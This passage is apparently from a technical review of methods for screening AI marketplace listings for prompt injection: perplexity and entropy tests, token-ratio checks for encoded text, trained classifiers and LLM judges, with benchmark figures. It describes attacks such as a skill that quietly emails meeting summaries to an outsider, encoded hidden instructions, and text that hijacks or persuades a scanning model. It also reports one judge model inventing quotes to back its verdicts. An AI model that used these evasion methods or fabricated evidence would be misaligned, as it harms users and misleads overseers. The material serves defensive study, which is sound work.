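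Pratap and colleagues point out that Gabriel Alon and Michael Kamfonas, who had proposed a filter of this kind, had already acknowledged that it would fail on prompts written by people. Alon and Kamfonas measured a perplexity above 1,000 for nearly 90% of the gibberish strings, but a person who invents a role-play has no reason to write such unusual text.

### Adding up small deviations

A fixed window can be too long for one attack and too short for another. Alshaalan and Rodrigues propose a test that needs no window. It uses entropy, which measures how uncertain the model is about the next token before it sees it, whereas surprise depends on the token that actually follows. The test takes the median entropy over the system prompt, a fixed text that the operator places before the user's message, as its baseline. It then expresses the entropy at each later token as a deviation from that baseline,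 scaled by how much entropy normally varies, and keeps a running total:

new total = max(0, old total + deviation)

In ordinary text the deviations are sometimes positive and sometimes negative, so the total keeps falling back to zero. A single strange word raises the total only briefly, but a long run of tokens with raised entropy can push it past the threshold. The point where the total was last at zero is an estimate of where the suspicious passage began.

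On one of the six models, LLaMA-2-7B, the new test scored 0.88, compared with 0.77 for the best window. It scored higher than the best window on four models, tied on one and scored slightly lower on the last. The accumulation seems to matter more than the switch to entropy, since a running total of ordinary surprise scored 0.92 on LLaMA-2-7B.

This approach suits prompts that start with normal text and end with an optimised string, the only case Alshaalan and Rodrigues tested. It would probably help much less with a listing that one author wrote in the same fluent style throughout.

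### Characters per token

Encoded text is another kind of unusual writing. An author can use a simple cipher or a standard computer encoding to hide an instruction from people and keyword rules, but a capable language model may still decode and follow it. Trained classifiers can also miss such text.

*Broken-Token* (Zychlinski and Kainan, 2025) proposes a test for encoded text that needs very little compute. Before a model processes any text, a program called a tokenizer splits it into tokens. Most tokenizers learn their vocabulary by repeatedly merging the pairs of symbols that occur together most often in a large body of text. Common words become single tokens, while strings that were rare in that text stay split into short pieces. Encoding turns common words into rare strings, so each token covers fewer characters on average.

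The test divides the number of characters by the number of tokens and flags the text if the result is too low. In an example from Zychlinski and Kainan, an English passage of 613 characters takes 128 tokens, or about 4.8 characters per token. Encoded with a simple cipher, the passage is the same length but takes 294 tokens, or about 2.1 characters per token. Their thresholds are between 2.69 and 2.92, depending on which of four tokenizers the test uses.

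The researchers took about 20,000 English prompts and applied five common encodings to each, making roughly 120,000 texts including the originals. The test separated plain from encoded text with an overall accuracy of at least 99.7% for every tokenizer. They appear to have chosen the thresholds on the same data, which would slightly inflate the accuracy. Because five sixths of the texts were encoded, the false-positive rate could be higher than the overall error rate, but even if every error were a false alarm, it would be no more than about 2%.

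Perplexity alone did not clearly separate the same texts on the three small models that Zychlinski and Kainan tried. They say little about why, but some encodings use only a few symbols in regular patterns, which may be easy for a model to predict once the passage has begun.

A long prompt dilutes the signal from an encoded line here too, and a sliding window again helps. The window can be very short because the test works on inputs of about three tokens. Zychlinski and Kainan show a window of five tokens.

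The test is much worse at distinguishing encoded text from ordinary Chinese or Arabic, which also produce few characters per token. Zychlinski and Kainan therefore add a check with GPT-2's tokenizer, which often breaks a single Chinese character into several tokens. Turning those tokens back into text one at a time produces a result longer than the original, which identifies the script. A platform could then exempt such text from the main test, but this would leave unchecked any encoded Chinese or Arabic, which Zychlinski and Kainan did not study.

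### Unusual is not the same as malicious

The malicious line in the meeting-notes example is short, grammatical and on topic, so a language model would predict most of it easily. It contains no encoded text, so its characters per token would be normal. A sensitive windowed filter might flag the email address, which is the only improbable part, but it would then flag the honest version of the listing too, because the words are equally predictable whoever owns the address.

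This limit applies to most of the malicious listings described earlier. Whoever writes a listing controls the whole text and wants people to install it, so they have good reason to write clearly. The campaign that Koi found relied on people following a fake prerequisite, and gibberish would have put them off.

Harmless text can also fail the tests. Shi and colleagues note that code, web addresses and mathematics naturally have high perplexity, and that one threshold or window size may not suit every topic. They calibrated their threshold on emails. Skills are likely to contain more commands, file paths and addresses than emails, so the same threshold would probably flag far more than 1% of harmless skills. If the platform raised the threshold to compensate, the filter would miss more of the odd passages it is meant to catch. Plain prompts should cause fewer of these false alarms because they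 are mostly prose.

Prompts in less common languages would be wrongly flagged more often, at least by a model trained mainly on English. Alshaalan and Rodrigues recommend checking false-positive rates separately for each language and subject, and recalibrating as the traffic changes. For a marketplace, this might mean setting separate thresholds for prose and code, and using a model that handles all the languages its authors use.

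### Where the tests are still useful

Statistical tests remain useful against optimised gibberish and encoded passages, which keyword rules handle badly. The tests don't need to recognise a particular attack, so they catch a new gibberish string about as easily as an old one. Shared prompts also seldom need a long unreadable passage, so if a test finds one, a reviewer can reasonably ask the author what it is for, even though it may just be an encoded image or an example in a security lesson.

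The tests can also show a reviewer where to look. Alshaalan and Rodrigues found that, on LLaMA-2-7B, 80% of the prompts flagged by the running total were attacks in which it fired only inside the optimised string. For windowed perplexity, the figure was 17% to 46%, depending on the window. If a test reliably located the suspicious passage in a skill with thousands of words of instructions, it would save a moderator a lot of reading.

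Cost is a minor obstacle for most platforms. Characters per token requires only a tokenizer and some arithmetic, so a platform could compute it for every upload. Perplexity requires a language model to process the entire text. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026), which searched more than 1.2 billion web pages for injections, rejected perplexity as too expensive and instead searched for 3,963 known phrases, with manual checks of the matches. A marketplace has far fewer texts. ClawHub already pays for a large model to read every skill, and a small open model could compute perplexity for much less. The platform would need a model that reveals its token probabilities, which some commercial services do not provide.

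Because the tests need little computation, a platform could use them to decide which listings a more computationally demanding scanner should read. Alshaalan and Rodrigues tried this with *LLaMA Guard*, Meta's safety classifier, on 17,297 prompts, about 4% of them attacks. The first version of their test let the classifier skip 42% of the prompts, and the second 34%, without reducing overall performance. But every attack in that experiment contained an optimised string. On a marketplace, the same arrangement would exempt the listings that read most smoothly, including the malicious meeting-notes skill, from the better scanner. High scores can therefore help select listings for closer inspection, but a low score doesn't justify skipping the other checks.

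## What do trained classifiers learn, and what do they get wrong?

A classifier learns from texts that people have labelled as attacks or harmless, so unlike a perplexity test, it can respond to what a text asks for. *InjecGuard* (Li and Liu, 2024) measured about 15 milliseconds per text for a typical classifier and nearly eight seconds for GPT-4o, so a platform could easily run a classifier on every upload. But a classifier depends on its training examples, and few public examples are shared prompts. *Embedding-based classifiers can detect prompt injection attacks* (Ayub and Majumdar, 2024) gathered more than half a million texts, of which only 153 came from a collection of ordinary shared prompts.

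### From labelled examples to a verdict

The developer first converts each labelled text into numbers. The classifier combines those numbers into a score between 0 and 1, and training adjusts its weights so that attacks score closer to 1 and harmless texts closer to 0. The developer then picks a threshold, ideally by trying many values on labelled texts kept out of training. Classifiers differ mainly in how they turn text into numbers.

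A word-frequency model counts words and pairs of neighbouring words. In the usual version, TF-IDF, a word gets a higher value if it is frequent in this text but rare in the rest of the collection. A standard method called logistic regression then multiplies each value x by a learned weight w and adds up the results:

z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Training also sets the constant b. When z is 0 the score is 0.5, and a higher z gives a higher score. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) trained a model of this kind in which the word "disregard" had a weight of 5.18. Suppose the rest of a harmless text gives a z of −1, for a score of 0.27. If "disregard" has a value of 0.3 in that text (an invented figure), it adds 1.55 to z and raises the score to 0.63, which is above a threshold of 0.5 regardless of what the sentence means.

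An embedding classifier uses a second model to turn each text into an embedding, a fixed-length list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. A simple classifier then learns from these lists. *Reflex-Guard* (Ahmed, Borsha and colleagues, 2026) averages the lists for a text's tokens into one embedding of 384 numbers. Embeddings can help with paraphrases, since two wordings of the same request should get similar lists. But averaging probably weakens the signal from one bad line in a long listing, much as it does for perplexity.

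Ayub and Majumdar tested this approach early on. When they plotted the embeddings in two dimensions, attacks and harmless prompts overlapped without a clear boundary, although one of their plotting methods kept only about a quarter of the variation in the data. Their best classifier had a ranking score of 0.764, where 0.5 is guessing. (They also report precision and recall, but seem to have counted harmless prompts as the target for some detectors. One detector that ranked no better than chance had a precision of 76%, which is the share of harmless prompts in their data.)

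A fine-tuned transformer starts as a language model with general knowledge of text. The developer trains it further on the labelled examples until it gives a score directly. A popular starting point is *DeBERTa*, a Microsoft model with 184 million parameters in its common version. It represents each token based on the tokens around it, so in principle it can distinguish "ignore" in a question about a software warning from "ignore" in a command. The versions trained by Shire and Kim and by Li and Liu read at most 512 tokens at a time, so a platform would have to split a long skill into pieces, and each extra piece adds another chance of a false alarm.

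### What ProtectAI and Prompt Guard 2 look for

Much of the research tests two ready-made classifiers. The security company ProtectAI fine-tuned DeBERTa to label a text as prompt injection or harmless. *PromptShield* (Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues, 2025) describes the other, Meta's original *Prompt Guard*, as a detector of both injections and jailbreaks. Shire and Kim describe its successor, *Prompt Guard 2*, as a classifier meant to catch malicious prompts, not only injections. Li and Liu note that neither company released the training data for the versions they tested.

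Neither description fits a listing whose author lies about its purpose. The malicious line in the meeting-notes skill is an instruction to email a summary to an address. It doesn't override anything or request harmful content, so a classifier trained on injections and jailbreaks would probably give it a low score no matter who owned the address.

### Near-perfect scores on familiar text

Shire and Kim asked whether good results on ordinary test data hold up on harder material. They assembled 35,000 English texts, a little over half of them attacks. About half of the attacks came from public datasets, and GPT-4o-mini produced the rest by paraphrasing. The harmless texts came mainly from public collections of questions and tasks, and GPT-4o-mini reworded all of them.

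Shire and Kim trained a TF-IDF model, DeBERTa and a smaller transformer called *DistilBERT* on 27,093 of the texts. They used another 3,989 to choose thresholds and 3,918 for testing. They kept all paraphrases and disguised copies of a text in the same set, so a detector could not score well by training on a near-copy of a test text. They trained each detector five times from different random starting points and averaged the results.

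Their main measure on ordinary test data is F1, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is high only if precision and recall are both high. The hypothetical scanner from the first section had a recall of 90% and a precision of 15%, so its F1 is only 0.26. F1 also depends on how common attacks are, because precision does, and attacks made up 53% of this test set.

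DeBERTa reached an F1 of 0.988 and DistilBERT 0.983. The TF-IDF model, which captures word order only within neighbouring pairs, was only slightly behind at 0.966. Words and word pairs were therefore enough to separate most of the attacks from the harmless texts, so the transformers needed to learn little else to score well on this test.

### Harmless prompts about security

The benchmark also has five stress sets, each meant to expose a particular weakness. The most important for over-blocking contains 1,472 harmless prompts about subjects such as security, system prompts and model behaviour. Shire and Kim took 872 of these from three public collections of conversations and instructions, selecting them by topic regardless of whether any detector flagged them. The other 600 were written to resemble attacks and include security lessons, guardrail designs and harmless role-play.

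The labels seem reliable. Two people separately checked whether 200 sampled prompts were harmless, and they agreed on 199. One of the two judged three prompts not clearly harmless, far too few to explain the results below. All figures use a fixed threshold of 0.5.

| Detector | F1 on ordinary test | Ordinary harmless texts flagged | Security-related prompts from public collections flagged | Curated prompts flagged |
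|---|---|---|---|---|
| TF-IDF | 0.966 | 5.1% | 46.2% | 33.2% |
| DistilBERT | 0.983 | 2.5% | 46.1% | 48.4% |
| DeBERTa | 0.988 | 1.2% | 31.4% | 48.1% |

DeBERTa flagged about one in 80 ordinary harmless texts but nearly one in three of the security-related prompts from public collections. Shire and Kim warn that these rates come from a deliberately difficult sample and do not predict false alarms in everyday traffic. On a marketplace, the harm from false alarms would depend on how many listings discuss security.

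Shire and Kim tried thresholds from 0 to 1 for their three detectors. No threshold gave any detector both an F1 of at least 0.95 and a false-positive rate of at most 10% on the prompts from public collections, in any of the five training runs. Among thresholds that kept F1 at 0.95 or above, the lowest false-positive rates averaged 23% for DeBERTa, 24% for TF-IDF and 28% for DistilBERT.

In one DeBERTa run, 32% of the security-related prompts scored at least 0.9 and 63% scored at most 0.1, with few in between. The wrongly flagged prompts scored about as high as real attacks, so a threshold high enough to clear them would also miss many attacks. Shire and Kim also rescaled the scores to make them better estimates of probability. This roughly halved the calibration error but left the false-positive rate unchanged, because this kind of rescaling never moves a score across 0.5. It also keeps the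 texts in the same order of score, so choosing a new threshold afterwards would not help either.

The result depends on requiring a high F1. When Shire and Kim used the stress set's own labels to choose the threshold, they could cut DistilBERT's false-positive rate on the full set to 5%, but its recall on ordinary attacks fell to 79%. Some platforms might accept that if other scanners could catch the missed attacks.

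The best threshold also varied widely between training runs. For DeBERTa, it ranged from 0.01 to 0.904, although F1 barely changed. A platform that retrains a classifier therefore cannot assume the old threshold will still work well.

### Learned shortcuts

The most likely explanation for these false alarms is that the detectors learned shortcuts, meaning features that often accompany attacks in the training data but do not make a text an attack. Researchers can see such shortcuts directly in the TF-IDF model, where the strongest signs of an attack, apart from very common words, included "tool", "internal", "disregard", "system" and "guidelines". Words about overriding instructions appeared in 23% of the harmless prompts from public collections, and words such as "system", "tool" and "context" appeared in 39%.

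One harmless prompt was a request for help writing a system prompt that would resist attempts to hijack a legal research tool. The TF-IDF model scored it 0.85. A platform that lists custom assistants would presumably want to encourage prompts like that.

Shire and Kim's minimal baseline, a set of hand-written rules, made the same mistake. It caught only 3.5% of ordinary attacks and raised no false alarms on the ordinary test, but it flagged 23% of the harmless security-related prompts. Vocabulary alone can therefore cause over-blocking, even without training. What the transformers learned is less clear. Their errors are also consistent with a reliance on vocabulary, but Shire and Kim did not examine the models' internal workings and call this explanation a hypothesis.

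Li and Liu had found similar behaviour two years earlier with *NotInject*, a set of 339 harmless sentences containing words typical of attacks. They chose words that ranked much higher by frequency in attacks than in harmless text, and GPT-4o-mini and three people with security expertise filtered the list. GPT-4o-mini then wrote sentences containing one, two or three of the words, and people checked that each was harmless.

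The original Prompt Guard flagged 99% of these sentences, and ProtectAI's model flagged 43%. In Li and Liu's example, a user asks whether to ignore a warning in their code. ProtectAI's model focused heavily on the word "ignore" and classified the question as an injection. A model's focus only suggests why it reached a verdict, but this example is consistent with the high error rate on the full set.

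Newer models do much better on NotInject. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) introduces a safety classifier called *LLaDA-Guard* and reports that it and Google's *ShieldGemma* flagged none of the sentences. The worst of the other models, *Granite*, flagged 1.8% of sentences with one trigger word and 10.6% of those with three. These figures don't measure recall. In Li and Liu's tests, *Llama Guard 3* flagged almost none of the NotInject sentences but caught only 28% of the attacks. NotInject has also been public since 2024, so developers of newer models could have trained on it.

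The form of a prompt also affects whether a classifier flags it. Shire and Kim took prompts from three public collections and marked the ones that assign the model a role, set up a fictional situation as an instruction, or tell it to run something. DeBERTa flagged 59% of the marked prompts and 25% of the rest. The collection a prompt came from had a smaller, separate effect, and the flag rate ranged from 5% to 37% across the three.

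This is a problem for marketplaces, because many shared prompts begin by giving the model a role, and skills routinely tell an agent to run commands. *PIShield* (2025) detects injections from a model's internal activity instead of the text's wording, but its developers acknowledge that legitimate instructions inside data can still trigger false alarms, and that the line between harmless and injected instructions is often ambiguous.

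### How the ready-made detectors performed

Shire and Kim also tested ProtectAI's model, Prompt Guard 2 and two others at their default settings, without retraining them. They warn against comparing these models' false-positive rates or recall with those of the in-house detectors, which had the advantage of being trained on data from the same sources as the ordinary test. They also separate injection detectors from broader safety classifiers. The table below therefore supports comparisons only within each pair.

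| Group | Detector | Recall on ordinary attacks | Security-related prompts from public collections flagged | Curated prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injection | ProtectAI | 86% | 8.3% | 41.0% |
| Injection | DeBERTa-PI | 94% | 82.5% | 77.3% |
| Broader safety | Prompt Guard 2 | 37% | 10.2% | 22.3% |
| Broader safety | Llama Guard 3-1B | 42% | 23.7% | 9.7% |

ProtectAI's model wrongly blocked far fewer prompts than DeBERTa-PI, another public injection detector, but missed more attacks. Its false alarms were mostly on curated prompts, so the 43% it flagged on NotInject, another specially written set, may exaggerate the problem for prompts that people write themselves. When Shire and Kim set a much lower threshold for ProtectAI's model, its recall rose to 91%, but it flagged 32% of the whole security-related set instead of 22%.

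Prompt Guard 2 missed nearly two thirds of the ordinary attacks. Meta may not have built it to find some of these, so the result is better evidence of its suitability as an injection detector than of its quality.

Shire and Kim suggest that training specifically on injections causes over-blocking, since the broader classifiers flagged fewer harmless prompts than the in-house detectors. This conflicts somewhat with their warning about comparisons between groups. A detector that flags less than half of all attacks would probably also raise fewer false alarms.

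### Unfamiliar subjects and formats

Classifiers can also miss attacks or flag harmless texts when the subject changes. Shire and Kim tested medical, legal, financial and programming texts, with 250 harmless texts and 250 attacks for each subject. DistilBERT was almost perfect on medical and financial texts but caught only 44% of the attacks in programming texts. It caught 99% of the attacks in legal texts but also flagged 25% of the harmless ones, a figure that varied greatly between training runs. TF-IDF also flagged 25% of the harmless legal texts, but it caught 92% of the attacks in programming texts.

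GPT-4o-mini wrote the attacks for this test, so real ones might be easier or harder to detect. The programming result is still a concern for skill platforms, because skills are full of commands and technical vocabulary. A classifier could perform very well on conversations but miss most attacks in that kind of text.

Changing the format of prompts caused even more false alarms. Shire and Kim took harmless prompts from the security-related set and reformatted each in three ways. DeBERTa flagged 72% of them when they were put inside a data structure, 80% when they were surrounded by other text, and 92% when they followed an introduction resembling a system prompt. These rates are not typical of harmless text in general, because DeBERTa already flagged 38% of the full set the prompts came from. But a custom assistant's instructions usually work as a system prompt, so a harmless listing could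 look very similar to the format that was flagged most often.

### Training on difficult harmless examples

One remedy is to add harmless texts that resemble attacks to the training data, so that the classifiers treat words like "disregard" as weaker evidence of an attack. Shire and Kim added 419 specially written examples, none of them in the test sets, and retrained both transformers.

| Detector | Prompts tested | Flagged before | Flagged after |
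|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | Curated | 48.1% | 0.1% |
| DeBERTa | From public collections | 31.4% | 31.0% |
| DistilBERT | Curated | 48.4% | 1.2% |
| DistilBERT | From public collections | 46.1% | 39.0% |

The retraining almost eliminated false alarms on curated prompts. On prompts from public collections, it made no measurable difference for DeBERTa, and the improvement for DistilBERT was too uncertain across five runs to rely on. F1 stayed the same on the ordinary test but fell slightly on unfamiliar subjects for both models. Using 100, 200 or 300 extra examples instead of 419 gave similar results on the public prompts, so writing more of the same kind seems unlikely to help.

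The detectors apparently learned to recognise the style of the added examples instead of what makes a prompt harmless. The original training data could have contributed to this, because GPT-4o-mini had reworded every harmless text in it, whereas the prompts in at least the largest of the three public collections kept their original wording. A detector that associated GPT-4o-mini's style with harmlessness would make more mistakes on prompts that people wrote.

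Li and Liu report better results from a more systematic version of the remedy. After training a DeBERTa classifier, they tested it on each token in its vocabulary alone. No single token can be an attack, so any token it flagged revealed a shortcut. They then had GPT-4o-mini write 1,000 harmless texts containing those tokens and retrained the classifier from scratch with these texts added. The share of NotInject sentences it flagged fell from 36% to 13%, and the share of attacks it caught rose slightly, from 76% to 77%. A conventional method for removing shortcuts reduced false alarms about as much but lowered the share of attacks caught by ten percentage points.

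However, GPT-4o-mini wrote both the extra training texts and the NotInject sentences, apparently from the same kind of prompt, so the improvement might be smaller on texts from other sources, as it was for Shire and Kim. Nobody seems to have tested whether difficult examples taken from real users' prompts would work better. A marketplace is well placed to test this, because every false alarm that a moderator corrects is a new training example from a real user's prompt.

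### Disguised attacks

Shire and Kim's detectors also caught between 97% and 99% of 405 attacks disguised by changes to individual characters. The training data contained the same kinds of change, which makes this result less impressive. The test also appears to have been fairly easy, since ProtectAI's model caught 91% of these attacks, compared with 86% of ordinary ones.

Reflex-Guard better illustrates how a classifier can fail on text it cannot interpret. Ahmed and colleagues trained it to recognise harmful requests and jailbreaks, so it is not strictly an injection detector. When they gave it 100 harmful prompts in a standard computer encoding, it caught only 7, because the embeddings of encoded text resemble those of harmless text. It caught all 100 after they added a step that finds and decodes encoded passages before the classifier reads the prompt.

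The classifier was the same in both cases, so the improvement came entirely from giving it readable text. This suggests that a platform should decode text before classifying it. Decoding only works for encodings that the developer anticipated, but the characters-per-token test described earlier could flag passages that the platform cannot decode.

Decoding doesn't help when a harmful request is disguised in ordinary language. Ahmed and colleagues also tested Reflex-Guard on 60 harmful requests framed to look innocent, and it caught none at its default threshold. They say a far lower threshold catches all 60 without flagging any of 2,000 harmless prompts.

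This claim is hard to believe because the paper's figures conflict. It reports that no harmless prompt scored above 0.027, so the default threshold of 0.25 should have produced no false alarms, but the precision it gives for its best classifier implies about 120. Until someone resolves this discrepancy, platforms should not count on a lower threshold to catch disguised requests without many false alarms.

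These tests all use fixed sets of attacks. An adaptive attacker could keep changing a text until the classifier accepted it.

### How low should the false-positive rate be?

Jacob and colleagues argue that most published detectors raise too many false alarms to be useful. Nearly all real traffic is harmless, so even a small false-positive rate can produce more false alarms than correct detections. They doubt that any provider would accept a detector that wrongly blocks 3% of harmless use. Their benchmark, PromptShield, therefore measures how many attacks a detector catches at fixed false-positive rates from 1% down to 0.05%. They also trained detectors on separate data, one based on DeBERTa and another on Meta's much larger Llama 3.1 model.

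| Detector | Ranking score | Recall at 1% false positives | Recall at 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI (version 2) | 0.705 | 2.0% | 0% |
| Prompt Guard (original) | 0.874 | 12.8% | 9.4% |
| InjecGuard | 0.765 | 20.4% | 6.6% |
| PromptShield (DeBERTa) | 0.976 | 43.2% | 31.5% |
| PromptShield (Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters) | 0.998 | 94.8% | 65.3% |

The ranking score can be misleading because it averages over all thresholds, including ones that no platform would use. For example, Prompt Guard has a better score than InjecGuard but catches fewer attacks when only 1% of harmless texts may be flagged. Model size and training data both made a large difference. With the same training data, the Llama version caught more than twice as many attacks as the DeBERTa version at that 1% limit, and reducing the Llama version's training examples from 20,000 to 1,000 lowered its recall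 from 95% to 62%.

Jacob and colleagues set the thresholds using the test data, which they acknowledge was a mistake. This makes every recall figure in the table somewhat optimistic. Their own detectors also had an advantage because the training and test attacks shared several patterns, although the exact phrases differed.

Even a detector's ranking score depends heavily on the benchmark. ProtectAI's second version scored 0.705 on Jacob and colleagues' benchmark, PromptShield, but 0.974 in Shire and Kim's test. Jacob and colleagues checked as well as they could that their test data did not overlap with ProtectAI's training data. Shire and Kim took many of their attacks from public datasets, some of which ProtectAI could have used for training. Meta reported that Prompt Guard caught 71% of attacks at a 1% false-positive rate, but it caught 12.8% on PromptShield. A developer's own figures are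 therefore a poor guide to how a classifier will perform on a marketplace.

A marketplace may not need a false-positive rate as low as 0.1%. If ClawHub ran a classifier on the 67,453 skills in its May 2026 snapshot, a 1% rate would produce up to about 675 false alarms, which a team of moderators could review over time. A false alarm is also much less disruptive when it sends a listing for review than when it blocks someone's message mid-conversation.

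PromptShield also assumes that prompts sent directly to a chatbot are harmless, because users are unlikely to attack themselves, so it labels all such prompts in its training data as harmless. That assumption fails for a shared prompt, since the person who runs it did not write it. A platform would probably have to retrain the detector on labelled listings before relying on it to catch malicious plain prompts.

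## Can a language model judge a prompt without being influenced by it?

A platform with too few labelled listings to train a classifier can instead ask a general language model to read each listing and give a verdict. This LLM judge can also assess a suspicious line in the context of the rest of the text, as ClawScan does in the last step of ClawHub's process. However, the listing's author wrote nearly everything the judge reads, including the parts that make a suspicious line look harmless.

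### From policy to verdict

A direct judge needs a policy and the text of a listing. *SkillScreen* (Huang, Quan and colleagues, 2026) tested several judges with a prompt that defined malicious behaviour and distinguished it from developer and security work that the user has authorised. Each request also contained the text of one skill, marked as untrusted so that the model would assess it rather than follow its instructions. Some models write out intermediate reasoning steps before answering. The verdict has a fixed format that a program can read, in this case a yes or no and a probability that the skill is malicious. The study counted a skill as flagged if that probability was at least 0.5.

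A platform can also ask the judge to quote the line it relied on, such as the one that emails the meeting summaries, so that a moderator doesn't have to search for it. But models sometimes invent these quotes. In *Towards a Risk Assessment of Malicious Skill Files in Coding Agents* (2026), judges read records of agents' behaviour to decide whether attacks had succeeded. In early runs, one judge made up supporting quotes for most of the successes it reported. The researchers then had a program discard any verdict of success unless at least one of its quotes appeared word for word in the record. The same check would work on listings, but it wouldn't show whether the judge understood the quote. According to *Trusting the Tool* (2026), which is about models that audit code, even correct verdicts often come with fabricated or unverifiable reasoning.

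### What a judge gains from context

The main advantage of a judge over pattern rules is that it can take into account why a phrase is there. For example, skills.sh lists a skill that detects prompt injection, so the skill's files contain many stock phrases from attacks. Gen Agent Trust Hub's April audit, *detecting-ai-model-prompt-injection-attacks* (2026), found these phrases in the instructions and in a script. It classed them as detection signatures or test cases and rated the skill "Safe". Gen does not describe its method in the audit, but the written explanations suggest that a language model produced them.

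The audit also covered the script, which analyses text on the user's computer and sends nothing out. Checking the script mattered because the skill's author wrote the documentation, and an author's assurance that an attack phrase is only an example is weak evidence by itself.

Huang and colleagues found a similar advantage over trained classifiers. One of their sources contains pairs of skills that are identical except for their commands: one version checks free disk space and the other deletes files. The two kinds of fine-tuned classifier they tested flagged all 90 harmless versions, while GPT-5.5, the model that ClawScan almost always uses, flagged none. GPT-5.5 also flagged only 1.1% of 455 harmless skills about security tools, compared with 17% to 30% for SkillScreen, their own classifier. Judges seem much less prone to the over-blocking described in the previous section.

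They do miss many attacks. The table shows the results on two test sets. Set A has 1,500 malicious and 447 harmless skills, and set B has 839 malicious and 545 harmless ones.

| Scanner | Malicious flagged, A | Harmless flagged, A | Malicious flagged, B | Harmless flagged, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SkillSpector (fixed checks only) | 10.5% | 0.7% | 1.3% | 1.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 72.1% | 0.7% | 42.8% | 0.9% |
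| GPT-5.5 with reasoning | 71.1% | 1.3% | 33.7% | 1.1% |
| GPT-5.5 with eight labelled examples | 87.9% | 2.5% | 60.4% | 2.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 65.9% | 2.9% | 28.8% | 0.6% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 56.3% | 2.5% | 23.0% | 0.9% |
| Grok 4.3 | 68.1% | 28.0% | 36.4% | 21.3% |

Reasoning did not help GPT-5.5, but including eight examples in the prompt raised its recall by at least about 16 percentage points. How a platform explains its policy may therefore matter more than how long the model reasons. The true recall could be somewhat higher than these figures, because some skills are labeled "malicious" because of code that the judges never received.

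*Behavioral Integrity Verification for AI Agent Skills* (2026) also found judges better than rules but far from reliable. On skills from real registries, a judge based on Claude Opus 4.6 had an F1 of 0.47, compared with 0.26 for pattern rules. In another test, a judge labeled a skill safe although it contained an encoded command that gives an outsider control of the computer. A separate check that could overrule the judge corrected the verdict.

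The best published result comes from *SkillVetBench* (2026), whose judge made no mistakes on 78 malicious and 22 harmless skills. The malicious skills included 19 prompt injections. VirusTotal flagged none of these, and ClawScan flagged three. The researchers built the test set themselves, and they acknowledge that 100 skills cannot prove the judge is perfect. ClawScan also uses a language model, so the judge's advantage over ClawScan must come from something else. In the same comparison, a language model given a simple prompt missed 26% of the malicious skills.

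### Hijacking and persuasion

A language model screening a listing can follow an instruction in the listing instead of assessing it. This is prompt injection against the scanner. The model can also apply the policy but reach the wrong verdict because it accepts a false statement in the listing.

The author of the meeting-notes skill could try to hijack the judge by including text that tells it what verdict to give. The author could also try to persuade the judge, for example by claiming in the documentation that the email address belongs to the user's own company. An honest skill could contain the same claim, and the judge cannot check it.

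Hijacking and persuasion need different defences. Marking the text as untrusted and training models to ignore instructions in such text can reduce hijacking. A fixed format for the verdict limits what a hijacked judge can do, at least if it has no tools, but the platform still can't tell a false "clean" from a true one. These defences do little against persuasion, because even a judge that treats the text as untrusted has to rely on the author's description to decide whether the skill does what it claims.

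Most of the evidence on persuasion comes from models that search code for security flaws. *Words Speak Louder Than Code* (2026) tested eight models on code in three languages, changing only the text around the code. The changes drew on three known human biases: the halo effect (a good impression of the author), framing (how the task is presented) and anchoring (an earlier judgement). Recall and the false-positive rate rose and fell together, while precision stayed about the same. The surrounding text thus changed how readily the models flagged code, but not how well they distinguished flawed code from sound code.

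If the result carries over to listings, an author who writes reassuring text effectively raises the threshold for flagging only their own listing. Anchoring could also affect ClawScan, since its model receives the other scanners' results before it gives a verdict. An author cannot simply invent these results, because they come from the platform's own tools, but if a scanner misses a problem, the model might be less likely to flag the skill.

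Findings from other studies differ on how serious the problem is. *Trusting the Tool* cites work by Alexopoulos and colleagues in which misleading descriptions of code changes hid 32 of 33 real vulnerabilities from automated reviewers. It also cites Thornton, who found that misleading comments had no significant effect on frontier models in a test of 100 samples. Alexopoulos and colleagues repeatedly refined their descriptions, which may explain part of the difference.

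In a third study cited there, removing unverifiable comments protected a judge better than telling it to distrust them. A marketplace could likewise remove statements about past security reviews or the author's credentials, and supply the publisher's history from its own records instead. It would have to keep the description, because the judge needs to compare the instructions with it.

### Cost, length and coarse scores

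Huang and colleagues paid between $4.30 and $8.80 per 1,000 skills for GPT-5.5 and Grok, and around $1 for the smaller models. At the higher prices, one pass over the 67,453 skills in ClawHub's May 2026 snapshot would cost roughly $290 to $590. A marketplace can probably afford this, but it has to pay again whenever an author updates a skill or the platform changes its policy.

Those prices cover only the first 8,192 tokens of each skill's main file. Most skills fit, since the median in one of their training sets was 1,367 tokens, but the judge receives nothing past the cut-off and none of the supporting files. Many current models accept much longer texts, but longer inputs cost more and, as described below, may not help the judge detect a harmful line.

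The probabilities that judges report are also coarse. Each judge used only 13 to 60 different values across all the skills in a test, so many skills had identical scores. Any threshold that caught 99% of the malicious skills in set A would also have flagged at least 87% of the harmless ones. SkillScreen, which gives a continuous score, needed to flag about 23%. Huang and colleagues note that a platform could get finer scores by asking a judge several times or by using the model's internal token probabilities.

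### Known-answer detection

Known-answer detection turns a model's weakness for injected instructions into a test. The defender picks a random string, called the secret key, and tells a detection model to repeat it while ignoring the text that follows. If the text contains an injected instruction, the model may follow that instead and fail to repeat the key. The decision rule is:

contaminated if k ∉ g(s ‖ x), otherwise clean

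Here k is the key, g is the detection model, s is the instruction to repeat the key, x is the text under test, and ‖ means that one text follows the other. The rule checks only whether the key appears anywhere in the model's output, so it does not require the model to judge the text.

Liu, Jia and colleagues (2025) found in *DataSentinel* that an ordinary model detects attacks only moderately well this way. It flagged 1% to 10% of clean texts, depending on the task, and missed up to 21% of attacks that used optimised text. They therefore trained a detection model to be easier to hijack, because a model that follows almost any injected instruction should fail to repeat the key whenever a text contains an injection, and so detect more attacks.

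The training alternates between an attacker and a defender. In the attacker's turn, a search program looks for text that makes an application carry out the injected task while the detection model still repeats the key. In the defender's turn, training adjusts the detection model to make this quantity as small as possible:

β × (average surprise at the key after clean text) − (average surprise at the key after contaminated text)

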